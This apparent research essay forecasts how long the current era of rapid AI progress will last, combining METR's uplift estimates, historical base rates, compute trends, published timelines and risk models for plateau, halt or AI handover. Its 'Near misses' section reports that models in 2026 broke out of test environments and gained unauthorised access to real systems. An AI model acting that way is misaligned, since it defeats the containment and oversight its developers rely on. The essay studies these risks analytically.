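Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report gains of about the same size. In informal polls, people who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR calls these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's gain is not the same as a company's. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May, it criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people rarely answer such questions accurately. The agreement between the estimates of 10 and 12 times should therefore count for little.

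The amount of code is a more objective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) estimates that the extra code alone implies a researcher uplift above 2, provided each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His figure is a lower bound for the spring, before the unreleased models existed, so it is compatible with an uplift of 10 in October but is little evidence for it.

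Forecasters had expected much less. Redwood Research thought even a fourfold uplift from Mythos was very unlikely, and said it would radically shorten its timelines if it came to believe in one. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her modelling, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to thezvi. Someone who trusts those expectations could reverse Cotra's argument and conclude that METR's twofold estimate is too high, because a tenfold uplift is implausible. METR's measurement is better evidence than a prior guess about uplift, but the two together favour the lower half of METR's range, between 1.3 and 2.

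### How strong is the loop?

Even if AI greatly speeds up research today, the loop may not sustain itself. Cotra thinks the loop could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, within a year. Ramez Naam argues that the loop would sustain itself only if it were five to ten times stronger.

The formula g = g₀/(1 − s) allows a rough comparison. If AI makes efficiency gains two to three times as fast and the pace has settled, the strength of the loop, s, is between 0.5 and 0.67, and would need to be only one and a half to two times greater to reach 1. If Naam's statement refers to the same quantity, s is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI speeds up efficiency gains by only 11% to 25%. That is less than the 30% speedup in overall progress at the bottom of METR's range, though it would fit the lowest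 of METR's alternative analyses.

However, the pace has probably not settled after a single year. The figure of 0.5 is too low if progress is still speeding up, but too high if AI gave Anthropic a one-off boost in labour, because researchers will then use up the easier ideas and progress will slow again. Scores over the next year should help show which is happening. A slope that stays near twice the old rate would suggest a weak loop with growing inputs, while a rise to three or four times the old rate would be a serious sign of a strong loop.

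Naam's main data, on OpenAI's own work, end in October 2026, before METR published its assessment, and don't cover Anthropic's unreleased models. But these data and the figure of 1.4 for all developers are evidence against assuming that every frontier company has doubled its pace.

Economists at METR also studied the question before the assessment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in July by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a model of whether feedback from AI could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. In August, Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. Public records show a change later than a company's internal scores do, but anyone can check them, so they are the natural place to look for an effect that Anthropic's redactions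 hide.

### What it does to the time left

If the era ends when AI reaches some fixed level of capability, faster progress makes it end sooner. That level could be a ceiling that present methods can't pass, or the point at which AI can do all the research itself. At twice the speed, two years' worth of progress takes one year. The table shows how long different amounts of progress would take, with each amount measured in years at the earlier rate.

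| Distance left | Speed-up of 1.3 | Speed-up of 2 | Speed-up of 3 | Starts at 2, doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 1 year | 0.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 5 years | 3.8 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 years | 7.7 years | 5 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |

A compounding speed-up matters most for capability levels that are far away. For a level only two years away, it makes little difference whether the pace stays at twice the old rate or keeps doubling. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's own data on research automation and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such a handover would end the current era while progress was at its fastest.

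Gott's rule also gives a shorter forecast if the era's age is measured in years' worth of progress. If the era began seven years ago and its pace doubled in the last year, it is eight progress-years old. Three more calendar years at that pace would add six progress-years, so the chance that the era ends within three calendar years is 6/14, or 43%, instead of the 30% found by counting calendar years. With the speed-up of 1.4 for all developers, the chance is 36%. Like the researcher clock, this measure is appropriate if the era ends through exhausted ideas or full automation, but not if it ends through a political halt.

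A weak feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, can keep the era going through a shortage of chips and researchers that would otherwise end it. If growth in computing power and efficiency both slowed as in the last case of the effective-compute model, progress would fall to about 5 points a year and the era would be over. But if AI made efficiency gains come 2.5 times as fast, progress would stay at about 9.5 points a year and the era would continue. The minimum speed-up needed is about 1.7 times. The shortage would still slow the loop, because its pace depends on the supply of chips and researchers.

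AI-accelerated research would bring more progress in each year of the era, whether it made the era longer or shorter. The best score rose by 36 points in a little over three years, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the whole frontier advanced at twice its present rate, the next 36 points would take about 15 months. The people who test new models for danger would have that long to prepare for a change as large as that of the last three years.

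## Combining the estimates into one forecast

A forecaster can now estimate how long the era will last from its age, from earlier booms, from its inputs and from AI's effect on research. To combine these, she uses each method to estimate the chance that the era will have ended by a given date, then takes a weighted average:

P(ended) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

Each p is the estimate from one method, and the weights w add up to 1. The dates are the ends of 2028, 2031 and 2036, about two, five and ten years away. A plateau counts from the start of the slowdown, so the half-rate test could take until the end of 2030 to confirm one that began in December 2028.

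### An estimate from each method

Gott's rule with an age of seven years gives 22%, 42% and 59%.

If spending booms and performance trends get equal weight, the record of earlier booms implies a 32% chance that the current era ends within three years. We can't tell from the list how the risk grows after that, because none of its cases ended between the ages of 7 and 18. If the yearly risk of ending is constant within each class, the chances of an ending within two, five and ten years are 23%, 46% and 65%. The ten-year figure is probably too high, since it implies that a seven-year-old spending boom has only a 10% chance of lasting ten more years, and one of the two spending booms on the list that reached that age did so.

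The estimate from inputs assumes that AI's help with research stays modest. In that case, the era reaches a plateau only if computing power and efficiency both grow more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of computing power slowing to 1.5-fold growth is 25% by 2028, 75% by 2031 and 90% by 2036. If that happens, suppose the chance that efficiency gains also slow is 40%, 55% and 70% by the same dates. Multiplying the two gives a 10%, 41% and 63% chance of a plateau. Including an invented 2% chance each year of a deliberate halt raises the totals to 14%, 47% and 70%.

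The estimate from acceleration assumes that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic lasts and spreads to the whole frontier. At that pace, the two calendar years to the end of 2028 bring four years' worth of progress at the old pace, five calendar years bring ten, and ten bring twenty. Suppose, again as an illustration, that AI has a 40% chance of being able to run the research alone after four years' worth of progress, 65% after ten and 80% after twenty. With the same 2% yearly chance of a halt, the totals are 42% by the end of 2028, 68% after five calendar years and 84% after ten.

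| Method | First weights | Second weights | Ended by 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule, age of seven years | 10% | 5% | 22% | 42% | 59% |
| Earlier booms | 20% | 10% | 23% | 46% | 65% |
| Inputs (illustration) | 40% | 25% | 14% | 47% | 70% |
| Acceleration (illustration) | 30% | 60% | 42% | 68% | 84% |
| **Average, first weights** | | | **25%** | **53%** | **72%** |
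| **Average, second weights** | | | **32%** | **59%** | **77%** |

### Choosing the weights

The first set of weights gives Gott's rule only 10%, to cover the part of the process that nobody understands. Giving it more would be a mistake because the forecaster has already used data on chips, power and money, and the same evidence would count twice. The record of earlier booms overlaps with Gott's rule, since both reflect how long trends tend to last, so the first set gives the two only 30% combined.

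The inputs and acceleration estimates describe different scenarios, and the forecast should weight each one by how likely its scenario is. METR's findings support the acceleration scenario, but later evidence is less favourable to it. In November, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

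Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic's experiment compute were twice its trend level, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast. He also cites an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By his calculation, this implies that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is only 10% to 12% faster. The survey doesn't measure what GPT-5.2 itself contributed, so the full effect of AI must be larger, but the survey result is hard to reconcile with the tenfold uplift that Cotra inferred for Anthropic.

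The first weights therefore treat a lasting, industry-wide doubling as a serious possibility but not the most likely one. The second weights suit someone who trusts METR's judgment of the redacted evidence and expects other companies to catch up with Anthropic. The median end date is autumn 2031 with the first weights and around the end of 2030 with the second. A sceptic who gave 10% weight to acceleration, 15% to Gott's rule, 35% to earlier booms and 40% to inputs would get 21%, 48% and 68%.

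The invented inputs affect the forecast about as much as the weights do. Changing the acceleration estimate's chance of a handover by 2028 from 40% to 20% would lower the first average for that year from 25% to 19%.

### Dividing the total among the endings

In this model, the inputs estimate covers endings by plateau or halt, and the acceleration estimate covers endings by handover or halt. Gott's rule and the record of booms don't distinguish between endings, so the next table divides their share in the same proportions. The table also sets aside one to three percentage points as a placeholder for a catastrophe that ends the era directly. This allowance excludes any catastrophe that follows a handover, because the handover would already have ended the era.

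| Outcome (first weights / second weights) | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 5% / 3% | 20% / 11% | 30% / 16% |
| Deliberate halt | 3% / 3% | 7% / 6% | 11% / 11% |
| Handover | 16% / 25% | 24% / 40% | 28% / 47% |
| Direct catastrophe | 1% / 1% | 2% / 2% | 3% / 3% |
| Era still going | 75% / 68% | 47% / 41% | 28% / 23% |

The weights affect how the era ends much more than when. Moving from the first set to the second raises the total for 2036 by only 5 points, but it raises the chance of a handover from 28% to 47% and roughly halves the chance of a plateau. Two forecasters could therefore agree that the era will probably be over by 2036 but disagree widely about how it will end.

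### Published forecasts

Most published forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability, not when progress will stop. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) expects it in 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community forecast in July was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which must pass a set of language, exam and video-game tests, and October 2032 for a "first general AI system", which must also handle a difficult robotics task. These forecasts predate METR's report.

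A 72% chance that the era ends by 2036 is compatible with the experts' median of 2050 for human-level AI, because their forecast doesn't require rapid progress until then. Progress could level off in 2031 and resume a decade later, or it could continue slowly the whole time. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work on AI and compute, Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", which is more directly relevant. This supports the estimate from inputs, though a drop from 14 points a year to 10 would be appreciable without ending the era.

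The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has changed its forecasts several times. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI taking over AI research in 2027, which was the group's single most likely year, though its members' medians were later. By January 2026 they expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to tportal's Croatian article *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August the group shortened its timelines slightly again.

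The largest change followed METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), from the same group, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means AIs that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to a handover, although a company could have such AIs and still keep people in charge. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) reports that Lifland's own median moved from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi puts the chance for 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

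*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published at the end of November, is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. They discussed an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
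| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| thezvi | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
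| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |

The combined forecast puts the chance of a handover by the end of 2028 at 16% or 25%, depending on the weights. That is near Erdil's figure, although the event he forecasts is more demanding. It is far below Kokotajlo's figure, and even putting all the weight on acceleration would raise it only to 39%. The combined forecast also allows for deliberate halts, which the November update excludes.

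Lifland and colleagues support their forecast with several extrapolations, whose dates range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own data or both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A speed-up as large as the one the group infers from METR's report had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model from before the report. That model may have been wrong, or the measurement may be too high. Adding their forecast to the table as a fifth method would count METR's report twice.

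Tadepalli has another objection to the 35% to 65% range. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which is little evidence of whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon master every other kind of work. That could depend on data from other fields, which would take time to collect. This objection applies to estimates of when AI will surpass all experts, and is weaker against an early handover.

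### How recent forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what had happened. Some of his results concern his own predictions.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
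| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
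| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers | Median of about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, not yet verified |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd was more optimistic than most, yet his forecasts were too slow on both tests in the table. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic. Todd says that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. He estimates that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered unlikely, is close to its deadline.

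Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. Forecasts for a test of AI research tasks were also about right, while those for a cybersecurity test were 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters in Todd's review also correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

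How AI has compared with forecasts also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. Naam uses such internal data to argue that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could complete, which is hard to reconcile with Todd's 70% to 90%. Todd relies largely on benchmarks and revenue, which are weaker evidence about AI's ability to take over research.

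Eighteen months of results should change the weights only a little. The misses are not independent, because many occurred when forecasters weren't sure that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and it did. Todd also chose the questions himself, and none tested a forecast of when progress would stop. If this record is one and a half times as likely with a lasting acceleration under way as without one, the weight on acceleration should rise from 30% to 39%, which raises the chance that the era ends by 2028 from 25% to 27%. A forecaster who has already raised that weight because of the fast progress of 2025 and 2026 should not raise it again for Todd's results, which largely record the same progress.

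## From the length of the era to the risk of catastrophe

The combined forecast gives the era about a 72% chance of ending by 2036. Turning that into a risk of catastrophe requires an assumption about where the danger comes from. The danger could build up year by year, arrive with a certain level of capability, or depend on how well people have prepared by then.

### Three models of the risk

In the simplest model, every year of the era carries the same hazard h, so:

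P(catastrophe within t years) = 1 − (1 − h)^t

A 2% annual risk of catastrophe adds up to 5.9% over three years, 13% over seven and 33% over twenty. This is a state risk, which Goff (2025) defines as one that applies for each unit of time at a fixed level of technology. Misuse of AI systems already on sale is an example. Such a risk must be quoted with its period, because the same hazard can look negligible over a short period and alarming over a long one. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) criticises calculations that focus on cumulative risk when they should use the risk in each period.

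Using the median length of the era in this formula is also a mistake. Under Gott's rule, a seven-year-old era has a median of seven more years, over which a 2% annual hazard adds up to a 13% risk. But the average risk over all the possible lengths, weighted by their probability under the rule, is 25%, because some eras last for many decades.

Other dangers come from crossing a threshold, such as the first AI that can do all AI research alone. Toby Ord calls this a transition risk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it a step risk, according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Then:

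P(catastrophe) = P(the era reaches the threshold) × P(catastrophe if it does)

If the era has a 60% chance of reaching the threshold, and reaching it carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the overall risk is 12%, whether the threshold is one year away or fifteen. Similarly, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an economic model to show that bringing risky experiments forward leaves the cumulative risk unchanged. This doesn't hold when danger rises more than proportionally with the pace, for example because two risky experiments are harder to supervise at the same time than one after the other.

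In the last model, the danger at the threshold shrinks as people learn to make AI safe, so reaching the threshold early is more dangerous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon, but can't wait forever. Considering only people alive today, Bostrom finds it is often best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. His conclusion is about which risks are worth taking, so someone can accept it and still think the risk is very high.

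### When a short era is good news

Whether a shorter era means less risk depends on how it ends. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each year of the era carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that AI progress would stop short of a dangerous level if the era ended in a plateau, but would pass that level if it ended with AI taking over the research. If that handover happened today, the chance of catastrophe would be 30%, and every five years of preparation would halve it.

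| How the era ends | Risk before the end | Risk at the handover | Total risk | Total if preparation does not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau after 3 years | 3% | None | 3% | 3% |
| Plateau after 10 years | 10% | None | 10% | 10% |
| Handover after 3 years | 3% | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Handover after 10 years | 10% | 7.5% | 16% | 37% |

A forecaster who learns that the era will last three years rather than ten should lower her estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 3% if she expects a plateau, but raise it from 16% to 22% if she expects a handover. But if preparation does no good, an early handover is slightly better than a late one, because it leaves less time for something else to go wrong first. People who disagree about whether safety research works can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same forecast.

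The rows for a plateau are somewhat too favourable, because companies would keep selling the systems they already had. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stagnation isn't perfectly safe once any risky technology exists. Further progress can lower the risk by producing protective technology or making society rich enough to pay for more safety.

In the combined forecast, learning that the era would end by 2028 would be bad news, because early endings are more likely than later ones to be handovers. The first set of weights gives a 25% chance of an ending by 2028, and handovers account for 16 of those 25 percentage points. For endings between 2032 and 2036, they account for only 4 of 19 points. The risk of catastrophe also depends on the choice of weights. If every handover carried a 30% risk, those expected by 2036 would contribute 8 percentage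 points of risk with the first set of weights and 14 with the second.

### What builders have said

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Two of his colleagues publicly agreed. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduce the posts. The table adds two older figures from Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

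| Who | Date | Event | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | September 2026 | Human extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Next few years | None given ("could") |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None given ("could") |
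| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | By June 2025 | Superintelligent AI destroys humanity | None given | 10% to 25% |
| Elon Musk, xAI | By June 2025 | AI destroys the world | None given | Up to 20% |

Only Hubinger's figure has both a clear event and a time span. It is also unconditional, so it covers futures in which governments stop development or superintelligence takes longer than a decade. He considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, so nearly all of his 10% must come from futures with something like a handover. If the chance of a handover by 2036 is 28%, as under the first weights, he would have to put the chance of extinction after a handover at 36% or more. If it is 47%, as under the second, 21% would be enough. Two people who both give 10% can therefore disagree widely about how dangerous superintelligence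 would be.

Amodei's range for the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity is harder to interpret, because it could assume that someone builds such AI or include the chance that nobody does. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* described the same range as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", and noted that people use such figures for anything from literal extinction to a loss of control over society. Averaging Amodei's range with Hubinger's figure would therefore be meaningless.

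Coxon and Marks gave no probabilities, and "could" can mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Coxon later said that current models pose no risk of extinction, but that colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He made his warning of a catastrophe within a few years explicitly conditional on a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI do what its makers intend.

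News reports can also misattribute estimates. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes the 10% estimate to Anthropic in its list of key facts, but presents it as Hubinger's own in the body of the article. Anthropic's August assessment rated the risk from its models as low, though with less confidence than before, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

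### Are these numbers more than gut feeling?

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20%. He told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, agrees that all such figures are guesses, but thinks AI is much less likely than nuclear war to destroy humanity. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given a figure of 99.99%. Researchers with a reliable method would not disagree this much, so Hinton is probably right that the estimates are guesses. This does not justify a figure near zero, which would also be a guess.

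*Red-teaming existential risk from AI* cites Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which found that experts consistently overestimate the risks in their own field and that accuracy falls quickly as the horizon lengthens. Both findings are reasons to discount a ten-year forecast from an AI safety researcher. AI experts have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress, but that doesn't mean they have underestimated the danger.

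Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to go public, and frightening claims could raise their valuations or bring in regulation that favours established companies. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said that some of the messaging could be marketing. A commercial motive is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning, because he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The objection is stronger when applied to people who still work there.

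A bigger weakness is that the September warnings came from people at one company, which emphasises safety and probably attracts people who were already worried. The warnings are therefore far from independent. The size of the audience doesn't make them stronger evidence either. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, while a similar resignation from Anthropic in February had about one million. Lichtenberg thinks the later warning spread further largely because the public had turned against data centres by then.

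### What the safe years show

Frontier AI has not caused a catastrophe in the seven years since the scaling runs began. If the yearly risk of catastrophe were 1%, the probability of seven safe years would be 0.99⁷, or 93%. If the risk were 10%, it would be 0.9⁷, or 48%. The record therefore favours the lower risk by about two to one, and someone who started with even odds should now put 66% on the lower risk. Counting only the four years since ChatGPT weakens the evidence to 1.5 to one, and counting the 14 years since AlexNet strengthens it to 3.8 to one. The evidence is much weaker when the two risks are closer together. Seven safe years favour a risk of 1% over one of 2% by only 1.07 to one.

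The record also provides little evidence about dangers that have yet to begin. In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Scott Alexander distinguishes events that are spread evenly over time, such as asteroid strikes, from those that depend on technology, such as new weapons. Someone who lives for 100 of humanity's 300,000 years has a 0.03% chance of being alive for the largest asteroid strike, but new weapons were far more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in a century of the Stone Age. If AI becomes dangerous only at a threshold that nobody has crossed, the years so far are not evidence about what will happen once someone does.

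### The anthropic shadow

For human extinction, even the two-to-one figure is disputed, because nobody would be alive to observe the other outcome. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate such risks. (The term refers to human observers and has nothing to do with the company Anthropic.)

In their simplest model, a catastrophe had a probability P of happening in some past period, and people had a probability Q of surviving it. Given that people exist now, the probability that it happened is:

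PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the result is 1 in 11, or 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from the historical record would then underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history cannot be used to reliably estimate the risk of events that would certainly kill everyone. On this view, seven years without extinction are not evidence for a 1% hazard over a 10% one, because anyone who checks must have survived.

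Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that what matters is the evidence people have, not whether they could have found different evidence. In one of his examples, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the Mediterranean diet will find that none of them died of a heart attack before 100, which shows nothing about the diet. But if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it.

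To decide which case humanity resembles, Thomas imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She watches people survive for a long time and concludes that the risk to them is low. Someone on Earth with the same information has no reason to disagree with her, even though he could not have seen people fail to survive.

Thomas also explains where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong. Someone who already knew that P was 50% should expect survivors to find fewer catastrophes in their past. A forecaster instead knows the record and wants to find P. Survival is evidence that catastrophes are rare, while the gaps in the record suggest that they are more common than they look. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also finds that the simple estimate is probably sound.

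Thomas has the better argument, though it assumes that the ordinary rules of chance apply even to events that change how many observers exist, a premise that matters again in the doomsday argument. The dispute matters little for AI, because the record is short. Survival over a long period can be overwhelming evidence. In a calculation Thomas discusses, 200,000 years of human existence favour a natural extinction rate of 1 in 100 million a year over one of 7 in 100,000 by a million to one. Seven years of frontier AI provide two to one at best. The dispute also may not apply if the catastrophe is a permanent loss of control, since people might well be alive to notice it.

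### Near misses

Failures that stop short of catastrophe leave survivors who can count them. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments or gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A forecaster could use such events to estimate the hazard:

yearly hazard ≈ near misses per year × chance that one becomes a catastrophe

Four near misses a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, would mean a hazard of 0.4% a year. The chance per incident is hard to estimate. Getting through five incidents is 95% likely if each had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe and 59% likely if each had a 10% chance, so surviving them is weak evidence that they were harmless. A second model by Ćirković and colleagues, which treats both the rate of incidents and the chance per incident as unknown, likewise implies that the more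 disasters people have lived through, the less deadly each one probably is. The count of incidents is also unreliable, because companies that monitor their systems more closely will find more of them.

The chance that any one incident in 2026 would cause extinction was probably close to zero. Coxon says that current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. The incidents are better evidence of how well companies are prepared. Companies failed to contain systems much weaker than the ones they intend to build, so anyone who had assumed that containment would work should raise their estimate of the danger of a handover.

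Near misses can also reduce the risk by prompting people to act. Coxon calls the 2026 incidents "warning shots" and thinks they have made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, similarly said in 2025 that humanity would be more likely to rally as the danger grew. A forecaster who counts the failures but ignores the response to them will overestimate the risk.

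### Failed predictions of doom

People have often predicted that technology would destroy civilisation, and so far they have been wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) gives several examples, including the scholar Hans Morgenthau's declaration in 1979 that the world was moving towards a nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. Mueller, a political scientist, thinks that today's forecasters are merely more careful, because those who gave a 10% chance of extinction can claim to have been 90% right if humanity is still here in ten years.

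Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly test a forecast of one. Their probability would be 90% if the risk over that decade was 10%, and 99% if it was 1%, so they would favour the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1. Evidence about the steps that lead to catastrophe, such as whether AI takes over its own development and whether people can still control it if it does, is more useful.

The record of failed predictions gives very different base rates depending on which predictions count. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* describes five popular fears since the First World War: ever more destructive weapons, nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, and global warming. If none of the five predictions came true, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 14% chance, which is no lower than Hubinger's figure. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* discusses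 Ryan Briggs's version of the argument, which includes religious prophecies. If including them brought the count to 200 failures, the estimate would fall to 0.5%. Laplace's rule also tends to overstate rare risks, because it starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

Counting past disasters gives a firmer starting point. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, 11 events since 1500 killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate was 0.2% a year. If every tenfold increase in severity made events ten times rarer, the extinction rate would be 0.02% a year, or 0.2% a decade. That is a large extrapolation, but it fits the economist Bryan Caplan's argument, on his blog Bet On It, that true disasters must be extremely rare for humanity to have got this far.

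The usual reply is that an AI more capable than people has no precedent, so the failure of earlier fears is not much of a guide. *Memetic Judo #1* accepts the argument from failed prophets as valid but weak, because the argument naively extrapolates a historical trend. Some warnings may also have failed to come true because people heeded them. Palladium notes that the fear of modern weapons after 1918 helped produce the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship construction.

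These replies weaken the base rate, but they don't support any particular higher number. A builder who starts from 0.2% a decade and ends at 10% needs evidence about 55 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. The case that a handover is near, and that nobody yet knows how to control what follows, might be that strong for someone who accepts both parts. It is much weaker for someone who expects a plateau or thinks control will be manageable.

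## The doomsday argument and the main objections to it

The doomsday argument is an attempt to use the number of people born so far to forecast how long humanity will last. It concerns extinction from any cause. Its supporters think this number is evidence that humanity will end early, and much stronger evidence than any record of past disasters.

### From two urns to the human race

One of two identical urns contains ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other contains a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A woman chooses an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing a 7 was 1 in 10 from the ten-ball urn and 1 in a million from the other, so the probability that she chose the ten-ball urn is now 99.999%.

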